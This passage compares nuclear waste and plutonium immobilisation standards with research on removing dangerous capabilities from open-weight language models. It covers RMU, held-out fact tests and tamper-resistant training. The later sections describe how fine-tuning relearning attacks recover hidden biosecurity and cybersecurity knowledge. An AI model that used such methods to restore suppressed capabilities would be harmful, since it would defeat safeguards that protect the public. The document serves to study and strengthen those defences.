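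A Roman shipwreck provides a much longer check. The ship sank near the Mediterranean island of Embiez with a cargo of glass blocks, which had cracked as they cooled, as waste glass does, and then lay in seawater for 1,800 years. *Study of archaeological analogs for the validation of nuclear glass long-term behavior* describes a geochemical model that could simulate the state of a cracked block after that time. Libourel and colleagues developed the model in the laboratory before testing it on the ancient glass, so the test comes close to what ASTM means by confirmation.

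Preliminary work on the blocks estimated that their outer surfaces had lost about 200 micrometres. Surfaces inside the cracks had altered 10 to 100 times less, because the water there hardly moved and minerals had filled the cracks. Cracks therefore add less to the damage than their surface area suggests.

The next table converts these results to a common unit, as if each rate stayed constant. The figure for K-26 assumes the same density as ISG.

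| Glass | Basis | Micrometres per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| ISG, pure water at 25 °C | Initial rate in the laboratory | 730 |
| K-26, loamy soil | Rate after 16 years | 320 |
| Roman glass, seawater | Estimate for outer surfaces over 1,800 years | 110 |
| Chalk River glass, soil | Average over about 20 years | 20 |
| ISG, residual rate | Three to five orders of magnitude below the initial rate | 0.007 to 0.7 |

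The table is not a ranking, because the glasses and their surroundings differ. All three glasses outside the laboratory have rates between the two ISG rates, and well above the slower one. One likely reason is that rain and seawater keep carrying silica away, which a sealed vessel prevents. Conditions in a deep repository, where water barely moves, should be closer to those in the sealed vessel.

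Volcanic glass provides the longest record, although it is better evidence about the mechanism than about the rate. Basaltic glass weathers to palagonite, a crust of very fine iron-rich clays. Jantzen, Kaplan and colleagues note that several researchers have seen the same kind of layer form on iron-bearing waste glasses, and such clays are associated with a lasting slow rate of corrosion. Libourel, Verney-Carron and colleagues argue that natural and archaeological glasses can be used to identify the mechanisms and to check how well laboratory experiments predict them.

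In some comparisons, accelerated laboratory tests have not matched long-term alteration. Thorpe, Aldred and Creasey-Gray (2025), in *Comparison of naturally altered archaeological glasses from a marine environment*, examined lead glass ingots from the wreck of the *Albion* after 220 years in seawater. In short, hot tests in artificial seawater, the same glass altered in significantly different ways. Lead glass is chemically quite unlike waste glass, so this result is weak evidence of how long a canister will last, but it is a direct test of the accelerated method.

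A burial experiment at Ballidon, a limestone quarry in Derbyshire, England, suggests that short tests might miss the effects of changing conditions. Researchers buried nine kinds of ancient-style and modern glass there in 1970. *Insights into long term glass corrosion mechanisms from the Ballidon experiment* (Thorpe, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes samples removed after 52 years. The altered layers on the glass contained fine bands, roughly one for each year of burial, which may reflect the seasons. Dry spells had probably cracked these layers, letting water reach the glass directly. The pH of the mound had also fallen, from 9.5 to 9.7 when first recorded to about 8 by 2022. The team writes that no existing model can accurately predict the durability of any given glass in every environment.

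### How much a repository relies on the glass

No repository depends on glass alone. Thorpe and colleagues describe a series of barriers: the glass, a metal canister that sometimes has a second metal shell, a backfill such as clay, and finally hundreds of metres of rock. For waste to escape, water has to get through the outer barriers to the glass, and anything it dissolves has to get back out through them.

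A safety assessment estimates the radiation dose that people might eventually receive from the whole system. One of its inputs is the source term, the rate at which radioactive material leaves the waste. Because the long-term rate is so uncertain, countries have cautiously used the forward rate, as if the water around the glass stayed clean forever. Their assessments account for the glass dissolving slowly, but not for the further slowdown by a factor of 1,000 or more that experiments show.

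Choosing a worst case is hard because, as ASTM warns, extreme conditions don't necessarily give extreme results. For example, the lowest pH in a repository's expected range might be 3, but glass dissolves most slowly at around pH 7. The forward rate also depends on the water's temperature and acidity, so it is a safe upper limit only if the modeller gets those right.

Some programmes want to make stronger claims about their glass. France plans to bury one standard composition in one kind of clay, and the GRAAL model uses measurements on that glass to predict its long-term corrosion rate. Researchers have checked the model against archaeological samples but have not yet applied it successfully to a wide range of other glasses. At Hanford, the low-activity glass will go into a shallow facility, where the ground gives less protection than deep rock would, so the glass's performance matters more.

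Most European countries set no pass mark for a leach test. THERAMIN, a European project on heat treatment of waste, recommended basing any durability requirement on how long the waste needs to stay contained rather than on a threshold dissolution rate. Unlike the American benchmark, this approach needs at least an outline of the disposal site first.

Open weights have no such outer barriers. A developer who treated recovery the way nuclear engineers treat the source term would have to assume that the capability is recovered at the fastest possible rate, and no other barrier would compensate for that pessimistic assumption.

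### What the tests missed

Stage III, when the glass starts dissolving faster again, was the most serious surprise. Jantzen, Kaplan and colleagues call it "unexpected, and poorly understood", and place it at values of (S/V) × t between 20,000 and 100,000. The seven-day PCT ends at 14,000, so a glass could dissolve slowly throughout the test and still speed up later.

Researchers now have a fair idea of which glasses are at risk of renewed corrosion. *Accelerated leach testing glass ALTGLASS II (2017)* links renewed corrosion to zeolites and continued slow corrosion to clays. Zeolites tend to form on aluminium-rich glasses and in more alkaline water, while iron favours clays. Predicting when corrosion will speed up again in a particular glass is much harder.

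Researchers also disagree about how fast glass corrodes in Stage III. Jantzen, Kaplan and colleagues describe Stage III as a return to the forward rate, but in an earlier experiment that they discuss, a zeolite called analcime sped up corrosion without returning it fully to that rate. More recently, researchers seeded ISG with zeolite crystals instead of waiting for them to form. The glass then corroded more slowly than the forward rate even in hot, strongly alkaline water, and around pH 9 they could not detect any acceleration. Jantzen and Bibler also treat the forward rate as an upper limit on Stage III. An assessment that uses the forward rate therefore already allows for Stage III, even though nobody foresaw it. An assessment that relies on the residual rate needs evidence that the glass will not form zeolites.

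Researchers also disagree about why corrosion slows down. One view is that water pulls sodium, boron and other mobile elements out of the glass, leaving a silica skeleton that rearranges itself into a barrier. The other is that the glass dissolves completely in a film of water a few nanometres thick, and new material precipitates from the film. *Origin and consequences of silicate glass passivation by surface layers* concludes that neither is strictly correct when the water is saturated with silica. In its experiments, the skeleton reorganised into a material with pores so fine that only molecules smaller than a nanometre could diffuse through. Frugier (2025), in *Mechanistic insights on the alteration of nuclear waste glass*, is still working on how to describe this layer in a model.

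What could end the slow stage depends on what causes it. If saturated water protects the glass, a flow of fresh groundwater would remove that protection. If the layer protects it, cracking would be the bigger danger. In their review, Thorpe and colleagues mention recent experiments in which an apparent Stage III turned out to come from new cracks. In some tests, the slowdown may have another cause. Caes, Klinkenberg and colleagues kept two glasses in very alkaline water at 70 °C for up to about 1,500 days and attributed the slowdown mainly to a drop in pH (*Dissolution of simulated nuclear waste glass at high surface area*, 2024).

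Most of this research uses non-radioactive copies of waste glass. Some studies of radioactive glass found much faster corrosion, while others found little or no change. *In situ dissolution of the international simple glass* reports that, in a recent experiment, a British waste glass released 0.68 grams per square metre after 158 days under gamma radiation, against 0.40 without it. This difference is real but small compared with the gap between the initial and residual rates.

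Contact with a steel canister can also unexpectedly increase the glass's corrosion. Guo, Gin and colleagues tested this in *Self-accelerated Corrosion of Nuclear Waste Forms at Material Interfaces* (*Nature Materials*, 2020). They pressed ISG against stainless steel and left the pair in salt water at 90 °C for up to 30 days. For comparison, they pressed the same glass against PTFE, an unreactive plastic. The altered layer on the glass grew to about 30 micrometres near the edge of the contact with steel, but only about 15 against the plastic.

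The cause was a chain of reactions in the narrow gap between the steel and the glass. The corroding steel used up the oxygen there and released metal ions, which made the water acidic, and the acid attacked the glass. Iron from the steel and silica from the glass then formed a film, which took up silica that might otherwise have helped protect the glass. Outside the gap, zeolite-like crystals formed even though the bulk of the water had a pH of only 8.3. Such crystals had not appeared below pH 10 in earlier studies. The glass reduced the damage to the steel.

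The experiment used harsh conditions, with water far saltier than groundwater. The team justified this by saying that salt concentrates in such gaps. The water also contained oxygen, as it would at the proposed American repository at Yucca Mountain. Many other countries plan to use deep rock with almost no oxygen. A doubling of the layer in 30 days does not show that corrosion would stay twice as fast for thousands of years. The team suggested adding the mechanism to long-term models to find out.

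Two of the researchers drew different lessons from the work. In a statement from Ohio State, the university that led it, Guo said that "current models may not be sufficient to keep this waste safely stored". Joseph Ryan, a co-author at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, pointed out in an announcement by PNNL (2020) that many models already use the cautious assumption that the canister's walls do not exist or dissolve very fast.

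Ryan's point answers only part of the problem. Leaving out the canister is cautious because it ignores the protection the steel gives the glass, but it also ignores the acid and iron that the steel produces as it corrodes. Laboratories had tested the glass and the steel separately, so their tests could not have shown how the two interact. Guo and colleagues recommend checking that a repository's materials are compatible before settling on a design.

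## Has nuclear practice ever qualified a waste form against a thief?

After the Cold War, the people planning the disposal of surplus weapons plutonium came close to qualifying a waste form against a thief, but never completely did so. Leach tests and corrosion models deal with damage by water. The United States and Russia had tonnes of plutonium that they no longer wanted for weapons, so the planners also had to consider somebody trying to recover it. They agreed on a standard, designed a product of glass and ceramic to meet it, and asked outsiders to look for weaknesses. In 2000 an expert panel judged that the product would meet the standard if further work on it went well. The US government dropped the product two years later, before anyone had made it with real plutonium.

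### As hard to recover as spent fuel

The spent-fuel standard comes from the National Academy of Sciences' *Management and Disposition of Excess Weapons Plutonium* (1994). The academy wanted surplus plutonium to become "roughly as inaccessible for weapons use" as the much larger amount in spent fuel from civilian power stations. In *Clarifying the Spent-Fuel Standard*, a chapter of the National Academies panel's 2000 report, "inaccessible" covers how hard it is to acquire the plutonium, process it and use it in a weapon.

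Owners of highly enriched uranium can mix it with ordinary uranium until it is useless for weapons, but the National Academies' *Spent-Fuel Standard for Disposition of Excess Weapon Plutonium* explains that there is no practical way to do the same with plutonium. A country with the right facilities can recover plutonium from any solid it is put into. Planners could therefore only judge how much work recovery would take compared with recovering plutonium from some other material.

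The academy's panel chose spent fuel as the standard because there was so much of it. The academy expected spent fuel to contain more than 1,000 tonnes of plutonium by the time disposal was under way, compared with about 50 tonnes in the American surplus. If the surplus was easier to steal than spent fuel, it would add to the danger. Making it much harder to steal would achieve little, because a thief could go after spent fuel instead. The extra protection would also cause delay, leaving the plutonium in its most usable form for longer. The panel therefore treated the standard as both a minimum and a maximum.

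The panel considered only the object itself, meaning the smallest item a thief could realistically carry off whole. It did not count casks, vaults, alarms or guards because, it argued, bare plutonium metal in a strong enough vault would then meet the standard. A vault also does little to stop the government that owns it. The panel still wanted guards and eventual burial for spent fuel, because it did not think spent fuel was safe by itself.

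Much of spent fuel's protection against theft comes from its radiation, which fades. Between about 5 and 100 years after the fuel leaves the reactor, most of the gamma dose comes from caesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years. The panel's reference fuel was 30 years old. By the time it is 90, its radiation will have fallen to a quarter of that level, while nearly all of its plutonium-239 will remain. The barrier against thieves therefore weakens within a human lifetime, far sooner than water is likely to get through good waste glass. The panel advised governments to strengthen the guards and other outside protection as the radiation faded.

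### Cans of plutonium inside glass

The Department of Energy's *Record of decision for the Storage and Disposition of Weapons-Usable Fissile Materials* (1997) set out two routes for American plutonium. The department would turn some into mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides, and burn it in commercial reactors, leaving spent fuel like any other. The department would immobilise at least 8 tonnes that were unsuitable for fuel.

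The academy first considered immobilising the plutonium in glass logs like those at Savannah River, melting it together with the high-level waste so that nobody could carry off one without the other. But glass that could hold enough plutonium had to melt at around 1,475 °C, and caesium evaporates above 1,200 °C, so making this glass would have driven off the caesium needed for the radiation barrier. Engineers would also have had to prevent a chain reaction in the melter, and altering the plant would have delayed its main job.

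The department chose a design called can-in-canister instead. Workers would mix the plutonium into a ceramic and press it into discs slightly smaller than hockey pucks. They would put 20 of these pucks in each steel can, fix 28 cans to a rack inside a large waste canister, and pour molten high-level waste glass around the cans. The table compares a canister ten years after production with typical spent fuel, using figures from the National Academies' *Evaluating Pu Disposition Forms Against the Standard*.

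| | Spent fuel assembly | Can-in-canister |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 250 to 670 kg | 2,500 kg |
| Plutonium | 2.5 to 6 kg | 29 kg |
| Plutonium as a share of mass | About 1 per cent | About 1 per cent |
| Radiation at one metre | 500 to 800 rem per hour | 500 rem per hour |

A person one metre from either object would receive a potentially fatal radiation dose in an hour. By these figures, the canister is about as radioactive and as dilute as spent fuel, and much harder to move.

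The figures describe the whole canister, though. Most of the mass and nearly all of the radiation came from the glass and steel around the cans. The ceramic inside the cans, which held the plutonium, was about a tenth plutonium by weight and only weakly radioactive. The ceramic added a chemical barrier, since it contained some of the ingredients that most complicate extraction. But the barriers of mass, dilution and radiation depended on how hard it was to get the cans out of the glass.

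The new design would probably have done better in a leach test. The department chose the ceramic partly because it expected the material to last longer than glass in a repository. Keeping the plutonium apart from the waste made the product more resistant to water, but may have weakened its protection against thieves.

The radiation barrier also depended on caesium that another process at Savannah River was supposed to extract from the site's tank waste. That process had failed, and its replacement would not be ready before about 2010. Without that caesium, the canisters would have been less radioactive than the table shows. The panel accepted the figure only on condition that the department found enough caesium.

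### What the red team found

In 1996 the Department of Energy commissioned a red team, a group that examines a plan from an opponent's point of view, to look for weaknesses in all its options for plutonium. *Proliferation Vulnerability Red Team Report* (Hinton, Barnard and colleagues, 1996) describes the results of four months' work by fourteen people, most of them from Sandia National Laboratories and the rest from Los Alamos, Livermore and Savannah River. None had recently worked on the disposal programme.

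The team followed each option from the dismantled weapon to final burial and looked for stages where protection fell short. It judged finished products by the spent-fuel standard. For earlier stages it used the stored-weapons standard, under which plutonium should be guarded and accounted for as strictly as intact warheads. It considered theft by outsiders or employees, and the owner taking the plutonium back.

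It sorted the barriers into three groups. Accessibility barriers make the material hard to reach and remove. Observability barriers make it hard to do so unnoticed. Utility barriers make it hard to turn the stolen material into something usable in a weapon.

This review covered designs on paper that were still changing. Nobody staged an attack, and the department had not asked for a ranking. The team also warned that resistance to proliferation cannot be measured or calculated unambiguously, and the review had no equivalent of the boron concentration measured in glass leach tests.

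The team concluded that plutonium from any stage of any option could be made usable in weapons if someone removed enough of it, so the team put more weight on keeping people away from the plutonium than on its form. It found that the largest differences between forms came from whether they required radiation shielding and chemical processing.

Every option included transport and bulk processing, the stages most vulnerable to theft. During bulk processing, small errors in measuring large quantities of loose material can hide a theft. Each option therefore raised the risk of theft for a while before lowering it. Leaving the plutonium in storage avoided most of that temporary risk and gave the best protection against outsiders, but almost none against the owner.

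The team thought the immobilised products then on offer fell somewhat below the spent-fuel standard, because they were less dilute than spent fuel and the cans could be separated from the radioactive glass too quickly. The team expected that designers could fix this or that guards could make up for it, although the academy's rules did not allow the second remedy. Burial in a sealed repository would help all the options, because digging anything out would be slow and easy to see.

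### Different thieves, different barriers

Livermore, which led the design work, strengthened the rack and cans, and the academy's panel assessed the new version in 2000. The panel first considered who might want the plutonium: the country that already owned it, thieves working for another country, or a terrorist group. It then rated how much each barrier would matter in each case. The table shows some of its ratings.

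| Barrier | Owner takes it back | Theft for another state | Theft by a terrorist group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass and bulk | Zero to low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Low concentration of plutonium | Zero to low | High | High |
| Radiation during the theft | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Difficulty of chemical separation | Low | Moderate to high | High |
| Plutonium of poor quality for weapons | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

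Most of these barriers offer some protection against a terrorist group, but hardly any do against the owner, who has cranes, shielded plants and plenty of time. The exception is the plutonium's isotopic composition, its mixture of heavier and lighter plutonium atoms. Burning plutonium in a reactor makes this mixture less suitable for weapons, although still usable, while putting plutonium in glass or ceramic leaves the mixture unchanged. A group that would settle for a crude weapon would care less about this difference than a government that wanted to restore its arsenal.

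Radiation got a lower rating than one might expect because even a fatal dose may not stop a thief in time, and some thieves might accept the risk or not know about it.

The panel compared each product with spent fuel on eleven barriers. It did not convert the results into a score, because it doubted that any formula could replace experienced judgement. MOX fuel from ordinary reactors was better than the reference spent fuel on two barriers, worse on two and comparable on seven, so the panel judged it to meet the standard. Fuel from Canadian CANDU reactors, which comes in 24-kilogram bundles with about a hundredth of the mass of a canister and gives off much less radiation, did not meet it.

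Can-in-canister did better than spent fuel on mass and difficulty of disassembly, but much worse on isotopic composition. Experts disagreed about how well the glass would protect the cans at the site of a theft, so the panel wanted analysis and testing. It also wanted the department to find additives that would make secret processing easier to detect. The panel concluded that the product would comply if both efforts went well.

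### "Practicably irrecoverable"

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tracks nuclear material in most countries through a system called safeguards. Fattah and Khlebnikov's *A Proposal for Technical Criteria for Termination of Safeguards* quotes the clause that lets the agency stop tracking nuclear waste. The agency must first determine that the material has been used up or diluted until it is no longer usable, or that it "has become practicably irrecoverable".

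The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Radioactive Waste Management Programmes* (2025) interprets "practicably irrecoverable" to mean that producing similar material from scratch would be cheaper than recovering it from the waste. Recovery doesn't have to be technically impossible. The guidance adds that anyone who tried to recover the material would probably be noticed.

To apply the test, the agency asks what the final waste form will be, how much nuclear material it will contain, and how evenly that material will be spread. It then agrees on a maximum concentration with the country, usually case by case. The limit is lowest for loose waste, higher for waste bound into a solid, and higher still if that solid is so radioactive that anyone recovering the material would have to work by remote control behind heavy shielding.

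Even then, the agency keeps some oversight. For waste bound into a solid, the country generally has to tell the agency where the waste is, report any move, give notice before trying to recover any material, and put the material back under safeguards before recovery starts.

Hogue, Moran and colleagues, in *Algorithm for Establishing Safeguards Termination Concentration Limits*, propose a way to calculate the maximum concentration. They start from uranium ore, since a government that wants nuclear material secretly could always begin there, and compare the effort of recovery from waste with the effort of processing ore:

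T = c · W · Σ (k · E · H · V)

- T is the highest concentration at which safeguards may end, in grams per tonne.
- W is the amount of material that matters for a weapon. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms for plutonium and 10,000 for natural uranium.
- E is the effort that a stage of recovery takes, relative to the same stage for ore, and k is the weight given to that stage. The sum runs over five stages.
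- H allows for shielding and V for the volume of material to be handled.
- c is a constant, chosen so that natural uranium in ore comes out at 1,000 grams per tonne.

If plutonium waste were exactly as hard to process as ore, only W would change in the equation, and the limit would be 1,000 × 8 / 10,000, or 0.8 grams per tonne. A can-in-canister would have held about 11,800 grams per tonne, nearly 15,000 times as much. Its ceramic and its radiation would raise the limit, but surely not by that factor. The spent-fuel standard is therefore far less strict than the IAEA's test. Plutonium that is as hard to recover as spent fuel is still worth guarding, and the IAEA keeps spent fuel under safeguards even after burial.

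Most of the protection has to come from dilution and any radiation, rather than from the solid that holds the waste. In the team's figures, cement doubles the effort of one stage, but that stage has a weight of only 0.05, so the total hardly changes. A ceramic raises the total by more than half, if the weights add up to one. The effort figures are expert estimates, and the team expects to revise them.

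Experts whom the IAEA consulted in 2016 also advised a safety margin, under which recovering plutonium or enriched uranium from waste should take ten times as much effort as producing it from ore. The proposed equation does not yet include this factor.

The academy and the IAEA both compared the work of recovering the material with the work of getting it another way, and neither used a leach rate. The academy's panel also considered who would be doing the work. Such a verdict can go out of date even if the waste form never changes. For example, waste that had counted as practicably irrecoverable would become even less attractive to thieves if secret production from ore became much easier. If governments put all their spent fuel in deep repositories, a canister in a surface store would become more attractive, even though it had matched spent fuel when it was made.

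### Three governments change course

In June 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. Russia would turn all of its plutonium into MOX fuel. The United States would do the same with 25.5 tonnes and immobilise the other 8.5. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2015) describes the appeal of this "dual track" and later American difficulties with the fuel route. After the United States gave up immobilisation in 2002, it relied on a MOX plant at Savannah River, whose costs kept rising until the government cancelled it in 2018.

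By 2016 American officials preferred a cheaper plan called "dilute and dispose". Workers would mix plutonium oxide with an inert material and bury the mixture in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a repository in a salt bed in New Mexico. The mixture contains no added high-level waste, so it has no strong radiation barrier, and the plutonium's isotopic composition stays the same. Its security depends much more on guards and on the depth of the mine, which the academy had refused to count.

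In April 2016 Russia's President Putin objected that the United States could dig up the diluted plutonium, purify it and put it back into weapons, whereas plutonium burned in a reactor would be permanently changed. He suspended the agreement that October.

The technical complaint was sound, and it concerned recovery by the owner, against which isotopic composition matters most. But in 2000 Russia had accepted immobilisation for 8.5 tonnes, which would not have changed the isotopes either. Hinton and colleagues had also thought it implausible that either country would secretly take back plutonium from a disposal programme, since both kept large reserves outside it and could declare less plutonium surplus. Putin's decree came with demands about sanctions and NATO forces, so reversibility was not his only grievance. In October 2025 he signed a law withdrawing Russia from the agreement.

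By then the United States had changed its plan again. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to stop diluting surplus plutonium, except where it had legal obligations to South Carolina, and to offer it to industry as fuel (Department of Energy, 2026). Wilkins (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Providing Weapons Grade Plutonium to Sam Altman* that the department invited companies that October to apply for up to 19 tonnes. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, said he did not trust the government to impose the right standards.

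The department chose five companies to negotiate with: Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, Oklo, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear. Talks over nearly 20 tonnes began on May 27, 2026, and were still going on when the department described them on June 22. The companies would pay for their own processing plants and have to submit security plans.

Burning the plutonium could eventually make it as hard to recover as the plutonium in other spent fuel. But it would first have to go through transport and bulk processing, the stages that worried the red team most, and this would happen at several private companies instead of one government plant. The department now also describes the plutonium as an energy asset, and the programme's purpose has changed to recovering it.

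Britain has moved in the opposite direction, from MOX to immobilization. Its plutonium came from reprocessing civilian fuel, and in 2011 the government provisionally decided to make it into MOX. The country held 140.9 tonnes at the end of 2023, including 24.1 tonnes that belonged to other states, according to *United Kingdom plans to immobilize civilian plutonium* (2025), a post by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts.

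On January 24, 2025, ministers announced that they would immobilise the British-owned plutonium at the Sellafield nuclear site. They aim to put it "beyond reach", in a form that is safer to store and suitable for deep burial (UK Parliament, *Plutonium Disposition Strategy*, 2025). The government said that it had also considered reusing the plutonium but chose immobilisation (Parallel Parliament, *Sellafield*, 2025). It also said that the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority is working on a ceramic (Parallel Parliament, *Plutonium*, 2025).

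Sellafield has since started on some of the more troublesome material, according to *UK achieves first plutonium milestone*, but it has yet to immobilise most of the stockpile. The authority still has to develop a method and get the government's approval for it. The aim is to put the plutonium "beyond reach", but so far there is no published measure of how hard it must be to recover, or for whom. A ceramic without added high-level waste would have the same weakness as the American pucks without their glass.

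### Digging by accident

Safety rules for repositories mostly consider people who dig into the waste by mistake. The US Environmental Protection Agency's criteria for WIPP cover 10,000 years and require planners to assume that companies will drill there for resources, at rates based on past drilling in the region. The agency treats accidentally drilling into the waste as the worst intrusion that planners need to consider, and it explicitly excludes drilling to recover the waste.

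Its rules for Yucca Mountain, the repository once planned in Nevada, are similar. Planners had to imagine a crew looking for groundwater who drill through a waste container without noticing, and calculate the radiation dose that people nearby might receive. The usual reason for leaving out deliberate intrusion is that people who knowingly open a repository take responsibility for what follows. That is reasonable when the concern is accidental exposure, but it offers no protection against somebody who wants plutonium.

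The agency's general disposal standards even require designers of repositories such as WIPP to keep most of the waste removable for a reasonable period after disposal, in case something goes wrong. Inspectors and guards deal with anyone who tries to remove it for another purpose. The safety calculations leave out people who dig into a repository deliberately, and a person who fine-tunes a model to restore a dangerous capability resembles them.

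## What would it mean for a capability to be sealed in, or absent from, a model?

A person who fine-tunes a stripped model may be uncovering knowledge that its weights still hold, or may be teaching it something new. Somebody who only asks the model questions cannot tell which, because it answers badly in all of these conditions:

- Hidden: the weights still hold the knowledge, but training has stopped it from showing in the answers.
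- Removed: the weights once held the knowledge and no longer do.
- Never learned: the weights never held it.

Vitrified waste is hidden, since all of it is still in the canister and the glass only makes it hard to get out. Glass holds waste more strongly by bonding with it than by encapsulating it. A capability that a model never learned is like waste that nobody made. A developer who says a capability is sealed in is therefore claiming much less than one who says it is absent.

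An experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) shows that a model's answers are weak evidence of whether a capability is absent or only sealed in. Researchers took a model that knew a subject and trained it to imitate one that had never learned it. The two then behaved almost identically. But when the researchers trained both on the subject, the imitator learned it much faster than the model it had imitated.

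### Holding some of the facts back

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ is the model's weights after training, U is the unlearning procedure, and Y is the right answer to some question. I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The paper's example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. Suppose the true date had been 1949, and a developer in that world had trained a model and then made it unlearn the date. If unlearning removes the date, the weights should look the same in both worlds, apart from random variation. The definition only works for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

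Nobody can train a model in another world, so Deeb and Roger estimate the answer with a test:

1. They choose facts that the model knows and that give no help in guessing one another.
2. They apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. They fine-tune the model on some of the facts.
4. They ask it about the others, which they have held back.

Fine-tuning a model on some facts cannot teach it the facts that were held back. If the model can then answer questions about the held-back facts that it couldn't answer before, the answers must already have been in its weights.

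Most of the experiments used Llama 3, a model with eight billion parameters. The facts included dates of twentieth-century events, questions from the general-knowledge exam MMLU, and a version of WMDP without its overlapping questions and tests of skill. Each test used 628 facts for fine-tuning and held back 157. Deeb and Roger tried three ways of unlearning: disturbing the model's internal representations, training it on wrong answers, and "gradient difference", which reverses ordinary training on the forget domain:

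L = −L(forget) + α · L(retain)

The main results are for versions of the model that had lost no more than 5 per cent of their accuracy on other subjects. Fine-tuning brought their accuracy on the held-back facts to at least 88 per cent of what the original model scored after the same fine-tuning. This figure slightly overstates how much knowledge was recovered, because guessing also earns marks. If the original scored 58 per cent on four-option questions, a model that knew nothing would still reach 43 per cent of that score by guessing. Even so, the fine-tuning showed that most of the knowledge had only been hidden.

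Unlearning looked more robust when the researchers first taught the model invented birthdays and then tried to remove them. Tests on recently added facts may therefore overstate how well a method removes what a model learned in its original training.

When the held-back facts return, the test proves that the knowledge was only hidden, but when they don't, a different attack might still recover them. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger presents the test to a wider audience, and a reader's comment raises the opposite worry, that perfect removal might leave a gap matching the missing facts so exactly that a little training on the subject restores them. The reply was that removal offers little security anyway if people can reconstruct the facts from the gap.

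### Disturbing the representations

The method that researchers most often use for comparison is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). As text passes through a model, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, called a representation. RMU fine-tunes the model so that text on the forget domain produces a meaningless representation, while all other text produces the same one as before. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives the loss in two parts:

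L = E‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α · E‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

- x_f is text from the forget domain and x_r is text from the retain domain.
- h is the representation in the model during unlearning, and h₀ is the one in the original model.
- u is a random direction, which *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes as a vector of length one, fixed in advance. The number c sets how far to push in that direction.
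- α is the weight given to preserving everything else, and E means the average over many texts.

The first edition of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) described an earlier version of the method, which chose its direction less arbitrarily. This version compared the model's representations of two prompts, one calling the model an expert in a subject such as penetration testing and the other calling it a novice. It then pushed the model's representations of dangerous text towards the novice side.

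RMU is meant to remove a capability but mostly hides it, at least by Deeb and Roger's test. Its nuclear counterpart is encapsulation, where the dangerous material stays intact behind a coating.

How much performance the model loses on the retain domain depends on how aggressively the developer applies unlearning. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), using RMU against biosecurity knowledge lowered a model's score on MMLU's other subjects by only 1.5 percentage points. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), using RMU against biology knowledge lowered a similar model's MMLU score from 65.1 to 45.5 per cent.

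Xiao and colleagues also offer an explanation of why the coating comes off so easily. Representations vary much more in some directions than in others. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and a long tail of minor components accounts for the rest. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes the dominant components, and these are also the ones that fine-tuning restores first. The team's approximate formula for the share of a change that fine-tuning reverses is:

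R ≈ 1 − e^(−b·σ²·T)

σ² is the variance along that component, T is the number of fine-tuning steps, and b is a constant. Suppose b·σ²·T has reached 3 for a dominant component. Fine-tuning has then undone 95 per cent of the change. For a minor component with a hundredth of the variance, it has undone only 3 per cent.

Their remedy, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant components from each representation before calculating the forget loss, so unlearning must act on the minor ones. The team tested it on Llama 3.1, again with eight billion parameters. The table shows accuracy on held-back facts after fine-tuning on the others.

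| Unlearning method | WMDP cyber (%) | WMDP biology (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model, no fine-tuning) | 57.6 | 64.0 |
| RMU | 54.6 | 49.8 |
| RMU with MCU | 53.9 | 48.7 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 37.2 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 31.6 | 26.4 |

MLP Breaking is another forget loss that makes a layer's outputs perpendicular to the original ones. CIR removes the dominant directions from each weight update. Both come from earlier work by other researchers, and they account for most of the improvement over RMU. MCU adds a useful further improvement when combined with them but does very little for RMU alone.

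The last biology result is still striking because the score is within two points of guessing, while the model's MMLU score fell only from 65.1 to 64.5 per cent. By the held-out test, this is close to real removal after training, which Deeb and Roger did not find with any method they tried. But Xiao and colleagues concentrated on relearning attacks and did not test whether clever prompts or compressing the weights would bring the knowledge back. If the knowledge really is gone, the method has no counterpart in vitrification, which takes nothing out of the waste.

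### Training against an attacker

Another approach accepts that the attacker will fine-tune the model and tries to make the fine-tuning fail. Tamirisa and colleagues call their version Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). It works as follows:

1. The developer applies an ordinary unlearning method.
2. It makes a copy of the model and fine-tunes the copy on the forget domain, as an attacker would.
3. It measures how much the copy has recovered.
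4. It adjusts the weights of the original so that the same attack would achieve less, while keeping its behaviour on other text the same.
5. It repeats this with other simulated attacks, for 750 rounds in the main experiments.

The developer minimises:

L = λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

attack(θ) is the set of weights after a simulated attack, and L_TR is low when that attack has failed. The two λs set the balance between resistance and usefulness. Working out exactly how each original weight affects the result of a whole attack would be very expensive, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and ignores how the shift itself would change.

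Tamirisa and colleagues got better results when L_TR rewarded entropy than when it reversed the attacker's own loss. Entropy is highest when the attacked model gives every possible next word the same probability. With the reversed loss, the model learned to spoil only the first few steps of an attack, and the rest went ahead as usual.

TAR asks much more of the retain domain than RMU does. The table shows accuracy on MMLU subjects unrelated to the one under attack.

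| Subject removed | No unlearning (%) | RMU (%) | TAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 67.3 | 65.8 | 54.9 |
| Chemical security | 68.2 | 67.6 | 57.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2 | 66.8 | 55.8 |

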